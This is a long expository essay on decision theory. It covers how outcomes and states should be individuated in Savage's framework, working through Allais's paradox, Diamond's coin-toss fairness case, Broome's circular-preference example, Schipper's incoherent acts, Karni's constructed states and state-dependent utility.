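Savage illustrated the same problem with a person who is going on a picnic with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. If owning the suit and owning the racquet are outcomes, he may prefer the suit until he learns that the picnic will not be near water, and then prefer the racquet. Savage replied that owning either one should be classed with the acts. The outcomes are what follows, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting idle on the beach while the others swim.

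However, it is hard to know how much of what follows an act to include in its outcome. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that a swimmer may get cramp and may then drown. How much a person wants the swim depends on how likely he thinks these things are, so the value he gives the "outcome" already depends on some of his probabilities. Broome suggests that a complete possible world, a description of everything that ever happens, might qualify as a true outcome. Nobody can fill in a table with complete worlds, but he allows that people can often choose a workable stopping point in practice.

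Causal beliefs help to show how much of an outcome's history its description needs to include. Suppose a person going to a picnic by a lake values a swim at 100 without cramp and 20 with it. If he thinks the chance of cramp is one in twenty wherever the picnic is, he can give "a swim" a utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 and leave cramp out of the description. But suppose the picnic may be at a warm lake or a cold one, and he believes that cold water raises the chance of cramp to one in four. A swim in the cold lake is then worth only 80. Because "a swim" no longer has the same value in every state, he has to mention either the water temperature or the cramp.

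### Allais's hundred tickets

Some outcomes also need to include what the agent turned down. In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020) examines this episode. Each choice is between two lotteries, each with a hundred equally likely tickets. The sums of money vary between accounts; here they are one million and five million dollars.

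| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Option 2** | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Option 3** | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| **Option 4** | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The agent chooses between options 1 and 2, and then between options 3 and 4. Many people choose 1 and 4. They don't want to risk losing a certain million, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the five million. Savage made the same choices.

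No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money can explain both choices. If option 1 has a higher expected utility than option 2, then

100 u($1m) > u($0) + 10 u($5m) + 89 u($1m),

and subtracting 89 u($1m) from both sides leaves 11 u($1m) > u($0) + 10 u($5m). If option 4 has a higher expected utility than option 3, then

90 u($0) + 10 u($5m) > 11 u($1m) + 89 u($0),

and subtracting 89 u($0) leaves u($0) + 10 u($5m) > 11 u($1m), which contradicts the earlier result.

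The choices also violate the formal version of the sure-thing principle, which requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any states in which both acts have the same outcome. Tickets 12–100 pay a million under options 1 and 2 and nothing under options 3 and 4. Without those tickets, option 3 is the same as option 1, and option 4 is the same as option 2.

Savage eventually decided that he had made a mistake. He reasoned that his choice would make no difference if one of tickets 12–100 came up. If one of the other eleven came up, both pairs offered him the same choice between a certain million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. He preferred the certain million, so he switched from option 4 to option 3. His preference changed when he looked at the tickets in a different way. Dietrich and colleagues stress that he did not start from the premise that rationality required him to obey his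 axiom.

The other way to remove the contradiction is to keep the preferences and describe the outcomes more fully. A person who takes option 2 and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing after refusing a sure million, which she may bitterly regret. Suppose that five million is worth 100 to her, one million 88, and ordinary nothing 0. Option 4 is then worth 10 and option 3 is worth 9.68, so she prefers option 4. If the nothing in option 2 were also worth 0, option 2 would be worth 88.32, slightly more than the 88 of option 1. But if "nothing, after refusing a sure million" is worth −50, option 2 falls to 87.82 and she prefers option 1.

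Her regret has to depend on the million having been certain, or on her knowing that she missed it. If she regretted only that the other option would have paid a million, she would feel the same regret when she took option 4 and drew ticket 1. The nothing under ticket 1 would then be worth −*r* in both cases. She would prefer option 1 to option 2 only if *r* were more than 32, and option 4 to option 3 only if *r* were less than 32, so she could not have both preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that people who lose with the riskier option in the second choice can tell themselves that they would very probably have got nothing anyway. If nobody tells her which ticket came up, she knows only that it was one of ninety, and option 3 would have paid on just one of those.

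Some people who side with Allais leave the outcomes unchanged. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, winning nothing has the same value in all four options, but how much it counts against an option depends on what else the option might yield. A *risk function* represents how willing the agent is to risk bad results for a chance at good ones.

### A toss between two claimants

The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem in 1967 about fairness. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Many people would rather let a coin decide than simply give the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", this preference requires

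u(Ann) < ½ u(Ann) + ½ u(Bob) and u(Bob) < ½ u(Ann) + ½ u(Bob).

These cannot both be true, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both of them.

The preference for tossing a coin makes sense once the outcomes include how the patient was chosen. Suppose it is worth 100 for either patient to receive the kidney after a fair toss, but only 90 if the hospital simply picks one. Tossing the coin is then worth 100 and picking a patient is worth 90. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's principle of fairness for such cases is to treat equal claims equally. The toss at least gives both patients the same chance.

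"After a fair toss" is a causal description. If the doctor tosses a coin and then gives the kidney to Ann regardless, Bob had no chance of getting it. The toss is fair to him only if he would have received the kidney had the coin landed the other way.

The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability, the requirement behind the sure-thing principle, by arguing that a coin lands either heads or tails, so the result that did not occur should not "contaminate" the value of the one that did. Broome saw some force in this, and asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. A person who prefers the toss can agree with both of them, because if the coin gives the kidney to Ann, Bob's transplant never happens, but the toss still took place and Bob still had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and let the agent value claims about what would have happened,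 which they add to the theory as separate propositions. They also note that Buchak's theory cannot explain the preference for tossing, because in her theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

### Can any preference be made consistent?

If the description of an outcome can include regret and fairness, it is hard to see what it must leave out. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But he prefers going mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

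His preferences go round in a circle, which the axiom of transitivity forbids. One argument for the axiom is that someone with such preferences might pay for a series of exchanges that left him where he began, but with less money. Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home. His ranking is then transitive, running from best to worst: home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home after turning down mountaineering.

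Anyone can do the same by labelling every option with the one it was chosen over or rejected for. Three options make three possible pairs, and each option appears in two of them, so the labels produce six different outcomes. Each pair then compares two outcomes that appear in no other pair, so the three choices can never form a cycle. Transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices that a person could actually make, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. The sure-thing principle can be emptied in the same way, since an agent can always say that getting nothing in one of Allais's choices is a different outcome from getting nothing in the other.

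Broome answers that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret might justify distinguishing two ways of getting nothing, and fairness might justify distinguishing two ways of giving Ann the kidney, but the colour of the ticket normally would not justify a distinction. If there is no good reason to care which trip Maurice turned down, he has only one way of staying at home, and his preferences are circular after all. Broome's alternative version lets Maurice distinguish the two ways of staying at home but requires him to be indifferent between them, which also makes his preferences circular.

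#### Objections to Broome's rule

Many decision theorists hope to maintain that some combinations of preferences are irrational but no single preference is. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome calls this position *moderate Humeanism*, after David Hume, who held that it is not irrational to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean cannot accept Broome's rule that certain preferences are irrational by themselves. Broome thinks she should give up her position, because without some such rule her consistency requirements are empty.

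If we accept the rule, we can't use decision theory to determine which preferences are rational until we know which differences it is rational to care about. Mamou concludes that the theory takes the agent's representation of her problem as given, and that a separate theory should determine which representations are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two other replies. One is to choose the description that best balances simplicity with fit to the rest of the agent's preferences. The other is to accept that any preferences can satisfy the theory, and to use it to organise a person's beliefs and desires instead of testing whether they are rational.

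Broome's rule also conflicts with the reason for adding detail to outcomes. Suppose someone irrationally prefers prizes that she wins with a red ticket. Under Broome's rule, winning a prize with a red ticket and winning it with a blue one are the same outcome, so an observer who follows the rule and sees her bet on red will conclude that she thinks red is more likely. To find out what she believes, he needs the outcomes to include everything she cares about, whether or not she ought to care about it.

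The philosopher James Dreier thinks Broome is too strict with Maurice. In his view, Maurice may keep his preferences as long as he really cares about what he is turning down. If Maurice had not noticed the circle, or had noticed it and not cared, his preferences would be irrational.

### The cost of detail

Every detail added to an outcome limits the states in which it can occur. With two kinds of weather and the outcomes "lemonade" and "cocoa", there are four functions from states to outcomes, and a shopper who knew the weather in advance could carry out any of them. If the outcomes include the weather, there are four outcomes and sixteen functions. Twelve of these assign an outcome to a state with the wrong weather, such as hot-weather lemonade to a cold day. If she also cares whether a friend comes, there are four states, eight outcomes and 4,096 functions, of which only sixteen make sense.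 The rectangular field assumption requires her to have preferences about all 4,096.

With Allais's choices, the impossible acts are exactly those the sure-thing principle now concerns. Option 5 differs from option 4 only on ticket 1.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 3** | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| **Option 5** | nothing, after refusing a sure million | $5 million | nothing |

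Nobody could be offered option 5. If the alternative was option 3, the chooser had no sure million to refuse, so ticket 1 cannot have the outcome in the table. If the alternative was a sure million, she refused it whichever ticket comes up, so tickets 12–100 should have the longer description too.

But the sure-thing principle applies to option 5. Options 1 and 2 both pay a million on tickets 12–100. If we replace that million with nothing in both, and keep the fuller description of ticket 1, we get options 3 and 5. So an agent who prefers option 1 to option 2 must prefer option 3 to option 5. With the earlier utilities she does, since option 3 is worth 9.68 and option 5 is worth 9.5. The fuller description saves the principle by making it apply to option 5, which she can never choose, instead of option 4, which she can.

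In Diamond's case, the problem comes from constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. For Savage, the value of "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" depends on preferences about the constant act with that outcome. If the states are heads and tails, this act gives Ann the kidney however the coin lands, so the toss was not fair. An act can therefore have this outcome in either state, but not in both.

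### Dreier's defence

Dreier thinks preferences about such acts do little harm, and he uses one to test Maurice. He asks whether Maurice would prefer staying at home *after turning down Rome* to going mountaineering. Maurice can imagine this choice but never face it, because if mountaineering is available, it is what he turns down by staying at home. If his only reason for leaving the house is to avoid cowardice, he should prefer to stay at home. If he still preferred the mountains, that would suggest he had invented the distinction to excuse circular preferences.

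Mamou describes two people for whom the test seems to go wrong. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the value of Rome changes, because being in Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else she turned down, so she fails Dreier's test even though she has an intelligible reason for her choices. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she enjoys the relief of having avoided Rome so much that she would rather stay at home after turning it down than go skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks it picks out the wrong reason for her choices.

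Mauricette's case shows that Dreier needs to ask about Rome and the mountains as well as about home. Alanis's case seems less damaging, because the value of staying at home does depend on what she turned down, which is what the test was meant to detect. Mamou objects more generally that the test is too demanding for people to carry out. With ten options, each labelled by the alternative turned down, they would have ninety outcomes to compare.

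How serious a problem the impossible acts are also depends on what a utility is. If it measures a real desire, the agent can work out how she would rank option 5 from how much she would mind the regret. She can understand the question even though she could not choose the option. If a utility only summarises preferences, as it does on Thoma's reading of Savage, her preferences have to explain her utilities, and it is unclear what her preference about option 5 could consist in. Savage later told the economist Robert Aumann that he was prepared to contemplate impossible acts. But it is much easier to imagine having refused a million than to imagine hot weather on a cold day, so Dreier's defence is more convincing in Maurice's case than in the lemonade case.

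### A working test

A detail belongs in the outcomes if the agent cares about it and it varies from cell to cell. She cares about it if, given two outcomes that differ only in that detail, she would give up something to have one instead of the other. The cook would give up something to avoid wasting an egg, but nothing to have the omelette in a blue bowl instead of a white one. She may also prefer omelettes on Sundays, but if it is Sunday whatever she does, she can leave the day out.

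To judge her preferences and not just record them, we should also ask whether the same concern affects her other choices. A person who defends her answers to Allais by appealing to regret should also try to avoid regret elsewhere, for instance by paying not to be offered a guaranteed prize that she knows she would turn down.

If an agent cares only about an effect, the description of the outcome should mention the effect and not its cause. Someone who wants lemonade on hot days because it cools her down can use the outcome "a cooling drink", which doesn't mention the weather. Getting a cooling drink on a cold day may be unlikely, but it is not a contradiction. Similarly, "nothing, and a pang of regret" could occur even if the agent was never offered a sure million, since people sometimes misremember what they turned down.

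This does not help when the agent cares about the cause itself. If the cook only wants to avoid feeling wasteful, she can write "five-egg omelette, and a feeling of waste". She could have that feeling even if the egg she threw away was rotten, since she never opened it. But if she minds actually wasting food, she has to keep Savage's wording, under which the outcome occurs only if the egg was good.

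## Checking which states and outcomes can occur together

If the cook minds wasting food, none of her six outcomes can occur in both states. Savage's theory still requires her to have preferences about every way of assigning those outcomes to the states. We can find the assignments that make sense in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that could occur in each state.
2. Count the functions from states to outcomes. With n outcomes and m states, there are nᵐ.
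3. Strike out every function that gives a state an outcome missing from its list. A state and an outcome that cannot both be actual are a *contradictory pair*. To find how many functions are left, multiply the lengths of the lists together.
4. For each function that is left, ask whether the agent could do anything that would produce this pattern of outcomes. If she could not, although each outcome is possible in its own state, the function is an *impossible dependence*.

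A constant act survives step 3 only if its outcome is on every list.

### The omelette

The two columns of Savage's table already list the outcomes possible in each state. Each column contains three outcomes, and no outcome appears in both. Of the 36 functions, 3 × 3 = 9 remain after step 3. Of the other 27, 18 contain one contradictory pair and 9 contain two. All six constant acts are ruled out, because each assigns one state an outcome that is possible only in the other.

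The pairs are impossible for different reasons. The wording alone rules out destroying a good egg when the egg is rotten. A six-egg omelette is missing from the rotten list because the cook believes that a rotten egg would spoil it, which is a belief about causes. A five-egg omelette with nothing wasted is missing from the good list only because Savage stipulated that she must use the egg now or waste it. If she could put it back in the fridge, she could have that outcome in either state, and twelve functions would remain, including one constant act.

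In Savage's version, the nine remaining functions correspond to the cells of this table. Each cell describes what the cook would have to do to get the row's outcome if the egg is good and the column's outcome if it is rotten.

| | Ruined bowl if rotten | Five-egg omelette and a saucer if rotten | Five-egg omelette if rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six-egg omelette if good** | **use the bowl** | bowl if good, saucer if rotten | bowl if good, throw away if rotten |
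| **Six-egg omelette and a saucer if good** | saucer if good, bowl if rotten | **use the saucer** | saucer if good, throw away if rotten |
| **Five-egg omelette and a good egg destroyed if good** | throw away if good, bowl if rotten | throw away if good, saucer if rotten | **throw the egg away** |

The three acts she can perform are in bold. The other six would require her to treat a good egg differently from a rotten one before opening it, which she can't do because she can't see through the shell.

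These six patterns are still easy to understand. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calls them *perfect information acts*. The agent writes down which act she wants in each state and gives the plan to an imaginary helper who knows which state is actual. With the utilities from the first section, the best such plan is to use the bowl if the egg is good and throw the egg away if it is rotten. This is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, compared with 93 for the saucer. The difference of 5 is the utility she loses by having to wash the saucer when she checks the egg herself.

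### Patterns that no act can produce

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes an agent who considers a coin flip and a nuclear attack. If the states are heads and tails and the outcomes are attack and peace, all four functions from states to outcomes pass step 3. The two that make an attack depend on the coin fail only at step 4.

The cook has plenty of influence over breakfast and lacks only information about the egg. The agent in the coin case could not influence the war even after seeing the coin land. A general with the authority to launch missiles could make an attack depend on a coin, so whether such a link is impossible varies with who is choosing.

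If the agent has no such influence, "heads" and "tails" are not full states for her, because they leave open whether there will be an attack. She can add this information to get four states: heads and attack, heads and peace, tails and attack, tails and peace. Each state then allows only one outcome, so only one of the sixteen functions is possible. Any function that makes the attack depend on the coin alone contains a contradictory pair, since it must assign an attack to a state of peace. In general, once each state specifies what every available act would produce, any impossible dependence that remains, such as the six patterns in the cook's table, is due to a lack of information.

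A bookmaker can make an outcome depend on the state in a way that the agent could not arrange alone. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, considers a race between two horses, Incumbent and Challenger, which can also end in a dead heat. If the states are the three results, "Incumbent wins" is a possible outcome in only one of them. The constant act with that outcome would amount to running a race that Challenger could not win. But a gambler can easily arrange to win money if Incumbent wins and lose it if Challenger does, because the bookmaker settles the bet after seeing the result. Money can change hands in any of the three states, so such bets pass both checks. Theorists who take their examples from betting can therefore easily overlook the problem.

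### Outcomes that several states share

Savage assumed that every outcome could occur in every state. Fishburn objected that the sets of possible outcomes may differ from state to state. He thought that if outcomes are complete descriptions of what might happen, it would not be unusual for two states to have no possible outcome in common. The cook's two states, for example, have none in common.

In another of Fishburn's examples, one outcome can occur in both states. A person has picked mushrooms that may be harmless or poisonous. If she eats them, she enjoys a treat if they are harmless, and enjoys a treat and then dies if they are poisonous. If she throws them away, the outcome is the same in either state. Three outcomes and two states give nine functions from states to outcomes. Only two outcomes can occur in each state, so four of these functions are possible, including the constant act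 of throwing the mushrooms away. If she minded wasting good mushrooms, throwing away harmless ones and throwing away poisonous ones would have to count as different outcomes. There would then be sixteen functions, and again four would be possible, but none of those four would be constant.

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, think that an outcome possible in one state is more often than not impossible in another. They imagine a traveller who can reach a nearby city by plane or train. She chooses the plane, then finds at the airport that the flight has been cancelled. The outcome "arrived by plane at six o'clock" is possible only if the flight operates. If she cares only about arriving by six, and a train would get her there in time, she can describe the outcome as "arrived by six", which is possible whether or not the flight operates.

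### Schipper's sixteen acts

The omelette example has no possible constant acts, and Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that this difficulty is general. He starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it would know the consequences of every action. This leads him to the construction described earlier, in which each state is a list of what every action would produce.

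In his example, the two actions are owning a firm and not owning it, and the two consequences are receiving $100 and receiving nothing. There are 2² = 4 states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from states to consequences. Only the four functions in this table make sense.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own the firm** | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Do not own it** | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
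| **Own it only if owning it pays $100** | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| **Own it only if owning it pays nothing** | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whatever she does, she receives $100 in state 1 and nothing in state 4. Each of the other twelve functions gives her nothing in state 1, or $100 in state 4, or both. Schipper calls these acts *incoherent*, meaning that each assigns to some state a consequence that no action in the model yields in that state. Both constant acts are incoherent because a constant $100 conflicts with state 4 and a constant $0 conflicts with state 1.

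The same argument works for any number of actions, as long as there are at least two consequences. For any consequence c, there is a state in which every action leads to some other consequence, so the constant act that always yields c is incoherent. Enlarging the model does not eliminate incoherent functions. With three actions and two consequences, there are 8 states and 256 functions, of which 64 are coherent, a quarter as before. With two actions and three consequences, there are 9 states and 19,683 functions, of which only 64 are coherent.

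Schipper argues that if a friend could give the agent $100 in state 4, accepting the gift would be another action, and the model should include it. This answers the objection that "incoherent" may be too strong a word for receiving $100 in that state. The expanded model would have eight states, and in one of them owning the firm, not owning it and accepting the gift would all yield nothing.

This answer depends on keeping states that the agent may have good reason to rule out. If she is certain that accepting the gift would yield $100, she can discard the four states in which it yields nothing. In each of the other four, she can get $100 by accepting it, so the constant act of receiving $100 becomes coherent. Eight of the sixteen functions on these four states are then coherent, instead of four. Schipper's result about constant acts holds for the full set of states, but it can fail for a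 smaller set that an agent reaches through her beliefs about what her actions cause.

#### Contracts

The acts in the last two rows of Schipper's table are not in his original list of actions. He interprets acts like these as contracts that make the agent own the firm in some states and not in others. Some theorists had claimed that the only observable choice in this example was between owning the firm and not owning it. Schipper replies that the agent could choose among all four coherent acts, which gives six pairs to compare.

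His reply is right only if the contracts are available. Carrying out the third row requires somebody to learn what owning the firm would pay before the agent commits to owning it. An option to buy the firm after seeing its results might make this possible. Without such an arrangement, the contract passes step 3 but fails step 4, as the cook's six unavailable plans do.

#### How abstract states hide the problem

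Aumann wrote to Savage in 1971 that Savage's theory allowed nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." The contradiction is obvious because the weather appears as both state and outcome. But decision theorists often treat states as elements of an abstract set, or identify them with the colours of balls in an urn. If we relabel Schipper's four states "red", "green", "blue" and "black", all sixteen functions look like ordinary bets, and paying $100 on black seems as easy as paying it on red. If "black" still stands for the state in which every action yields nothing, paying $100 on black is still incoherent, but the label no longer makes this obvious. Schipper considers three remedies and finds none satisfactory.

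### Building the states from acts and consequences

Karni thinks theorists hide important assumptions when they begin with a ready-made set of states. He begins instead with *basic actions*, which somebody could carry out, lists the consequences each could have, and builds the states from those lists. This lets the agent use her causal beliefs to exclude some states before anyone counts acts.

Fishburn had already worked through a small case in which a young man will propose to either Alice or Betsy, but not both. He cares only about whether he marries Alice, marries Betsy or stays single. Two acts and three consequences give nine states, but five of them involve marrying one woman as a result of proposing to the other. The remaining four correspond to the women's possible answers: both would say yes, only Alice would, only Betsy would, or neither would.

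There are 3⁴ = 81 functions from these states to the three consequences. If both women would accept, he will marry one or the other. If only one would, he will marry her or stay single, and if neither would, he will stay single. So only 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 functions are possible, and none of them is constant. Even staying single is impossible in the state where both would accept, because he is certain to propose to one of them. If he could also propose to nobody, he could stay single in every state, and 12 functions would be possible, including that constant act.

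#### A wife's operation

Karni's method can also remove a contradiction by changing the description of a state. In his correspondence with Savage, Aumann imagined a man whose sick wife needs a dangerous operation to survive. Both men took the states to be "she lives" and "she dies". The constant act in which she lives would then give the husband a living wife even in the state "she dies". Savage replied that he could contemplate her dying "medically" and yet returning to her husband in good health.

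Karni starts with the two available actions, operating and not operating. The husband believes that his wife will die without the operation, which leaves two states. In the first the operation would save her, and in the second she would die with or without it. But the husband can imagine a new treatment that would work where the operation fails. Once he adds it to the list of actions, survival is possible in both states. He no longer has to imagine that she is both dead and alive, because the second state now means only that she would die under the treatments currently available.

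This makes the constant act understandable, but no one can choose it because the treatment does not exist. Karni accepts that preferences about it are hypothetical. The case also shows why "she would die under either treatment" is a better description of a state than "she dies". The choice of treatment may affect whether she dies, so her death belongs among the outcomes.

An agent can also rebuild Karni's states when she discovers a new action or consequence. If she starts with two actions and two consequences, discovering a third possible consequence adds five states to the original four. If she instead discovers a third action that could have either of the original consequences, each of the four states splits in two.

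### Whose beliefs rule out a state?

Karni reworks Savage's omelette example to show that the agent should decide which states to exclude. The cook can inspect the egg in the bowl, inspect it in the saucer, or not inspect it. Each inspection could suggest that the egg is good or that it is rotten, which gives four states. The inspections would agree in two of these states, which are Savage's "good" and "rotten". They would disagree in the other two, which could happen if inspection is sometimes wrong. Savage left those two states out of his table, and so assumed on the cook's behalf that inspection is perfect. In Karni's version, the cook excludes them only if she believes this herself.

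An observer who excludes states too readily may wrongly accuse an agent of inconsistency. Schipper gives an example based on an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions, and someone draws a ball at random.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Bet B** | $0 | $100 | $0 |
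| **Bet C** | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| **Bet D** | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people find it natural to prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B pay the same amount on blue, and so do C and D. If we ignore the blue column, C is the same as A and D is the same as B, so the two preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

The table has only three states, although four bets with two possible payments each give sixteen possible states. Suppose a suspicious participant thinks the urn contains 30 balls of each colour and one extra ball that would make A and D pay but not B and C. For her, the four bets are worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so she can consistently prefer A to B and D to C. I doubt many participants have exactly this suspicion, and Schipper provides no evidence that they do. But an observer cannot dismiss the possibility just because he knows what is in the urn.

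But Karni also requires that people be able to observe and agree on what has happened, so that they can settle bets. If the cook throws the egg away unopened, she never learns whether it was good, so Karni treats "five-egg omelette" and "five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed" as a single outcome. That outcome is then possible in every state, and throwing the egg away becomes a constant act. This does not suit a cook who minds wasting food even if she never finds out that she did.

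His own states do not fully meet the requirement either. As he points out, a patient who has surgery at one hospital cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at another. The same is true of the cook if inspection is fallible. If she breaks the egg into the bowl and it seems good, she still does not know whether it would have seemed good in the saucer. A bet on whether the two inspections would have agreed contains no contradictory pair, but nobody could ever settle it.

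## Why impossible combinations leave utilities undefined

Savage's proof relies on comparisons between acts, including many that the cook has just ruled out as impossible. He needs few of these acts to find her probabilities, but a great many to find her utilities.

### How Savage derives the numbers

He starts with two prizes, *a* and *b*, and an agent who prefers *a* to *b*. In Gaifman and Liu's account of his definition, she regards event E as at least as probable as event F if she likes "*a* if E, otherwise *b*" at least as much as "*a* if F, otherwise *b*". His axiom P4 requires her to order the events the same way whichever two prizes he uses. Together with his other axioms, P4 ensures that she never ranks an event below an impossible one. It also ensures that if E is at least as probable as F, then "E or G" is at least as probable as "F or G", as long as G overlaps with neither.

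So far, events are ranked by probability but have no numerical probabilities. The observer in the first section got an exact probability by comparing the egg with a hundred equally likely tickets, but Savage could not take the tickets' probabilities for granted. He assumed instead that if E is more probable than F, the agent can divide the states into a finite number of events, each so improbable that F combined with any one of them would still be less probable than E.

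A long enough series of coin tosses would let us estimate the cook's probability that the egg is good. Seven tosses have 128 possible sequences. If she does not mind which sequence she stakes a prize on, each has a probability of 1/128 for her. Suppose she would rather stake the prize on the egg being good than on any 115 of the sequences, but would prefer any 116 of them to the egg. Her probability that the egg is good then lies between 115/128 and 116/128 (about 0.898 and 0.906). More tosses would narrow the range.

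All these bets are possible if the prizes are sums of money, since the cook can receive $100 whether the egg is good or rotten. But if the prizes are a six-egg omelette and a ruined bowl, a bet on the egg being rotten would require a rotten egg to make the omelette and a good one to ruin the bowl, which is impossible. Savage can avoid this problem by choosing other prizes, because two constant acts are enough to derive all the probabilities.

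He has less freedom with the utilities. To find the utility of an outcome x, he finds an event E for which the agent is indifferent between a constant act, which gives x in every state, and a gamble that gives the best outcome if E occurs and the worst if it does not. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, then u(x) = P(E). This method requires a constant act for every outcome, although Gaifman and Liu have since shown that two are enough. All six of the cook's constant acts are impossible, and so are the gambles between an omelette and a ruined bowl that she would have to compare them with.

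Three different problems can arise here:

- The description of an act may be contradictory, so that there is nothing to value.
- There may be several ways to complete the description, with different values.
- The agent's choices among acts that she could really perform may fit several pairs of probabilities and utilities.

### Nothing to value, or too many things

The outcome "five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed" has a utility of 70 when the sixth egg is good, and Savage's axioms require it to have the same utility when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook cannot check this by imagining the situation, because the destroyed egg would have to be both good and rotten. Aumann's act of getting sunshine if it rains has the same problem.

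Schipper suggests that people may choose between contradictory acts. They sign contracts that contradict themselves, and some of these contracts end up in court because the parties disagree about what they are owed. He concludes that such acts are conceivable and that choices between them may be observable. But a person who signs a contradictory contract presumably has some idea of what the other party will do, or of what a court would award her. Her signature shows how much she values that result rather than the contradiction itself. Two people could sign the same contract while expecting different awards.

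The six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg raises this second problem. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine a miracle that produces one, but she must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside real breakfasts, and for that she needs to know what the miracle is. In this table, the second column gives an invented value for each breakfast. The other two columns give the expected utility of "a six-egg omelette in every state", assuming that the omelette is worth 100 when the egg is good.

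| What happens if the egg is rotten | Value of the breakfast | Constant act, if P(good) = 0.9 | Constant act, if P(good) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egg turns good | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A neighbour brings another egg, and the cook owes her a favour | 90 | 99 | 95 |
| The rotten egg goes in, and the cook can't taste it but may fall ill | 20 | 92 | 60 |

In each row, the cook gives up a different belief about causes. In the first, rotten eggs can recover. In the second, she has a source of eggs that Savage's table left out. In the third, a rotten egg no longer spoils an omelette. Savage's method would record the value of the constant act as the utility of a six-egg omelette. Unless the egg turns good, this "utility" varies with her probability that the egg is good, although the method is meant to separate utility from probability.

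A defender of Savage could say that the constant act need not deliver an actual omelette, only something equally good, and Gaifman and Liu allow for this reading. Suppose that, if the egg is good, the cook is indifferent between a six-egg omelette and a five-egg omelette with $10. She could also have the five-egg omelette and the $10 if the egg were rotten, so they could serve as the substitute. But this works only if they are worth as much to her when the egg is rotten as when it is good, and we may not be able to determine that from her choices among possible acts.

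### The husband's bets

We cannot learn this from possible choices in the case of a husband whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Aumann described the case in a letter to Savage, which Jacques Drèze later printed as an appendix to one of his own papers, under the title *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) adds that the husband may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have it. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes from his bets.

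Suppose the husband thinks his wife has a 0.5 chance of surviving. A $100 prize would add 4 to his utility if she lived, because they could enjoy it together, but only 1 if she died. Her death would be a disaster whether or not he won, but that loss is the same for every bet, so it does not affect his choice between them.

A bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A bet on a fair coin wins half the time whether she lives or dies, so it is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.25. He therefore prefers a bet on her survival to a bet on the coin, even though he thinks they are equally likely to win.

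The decision theorist sees only the preferences. She can explain them equally well by supposing that the prize is always worth 2.5 and that he puts the chance of survival at 0.8. She could even suppose that he expects his wife to die.

| Chance of survival | Prize if she lives | Prize if she dies | Bet on survival | Bet on death | Bet on a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
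| **0.8** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| **0.2** | 10 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Savage's method selects the middle row because it assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. The wife would then go into the operation believing that her husband, the surgeon, thought she had a four-in-five chance.

#### Why this always works

The husband has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome to him varies with the state in which he gets it. Write u(s, x) for the utility of outcome x in state s. The expected utility of an act f is then

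U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(s, f(s)).

Suppose for now that every state has a positive probability. Take any other probability function Q that also gives every state a positive probability, and define a new utility function

v(s, x) = u(s, x) · P(s) / Q(s).

Replacing P by Q and u by v gives

Σ Q(s) · v(s, f(s)) = Σ Q(s) · u(s, f(s)) · P(s) / Q(s) = Σ P(s) · u(s, f(s)) = U(f).

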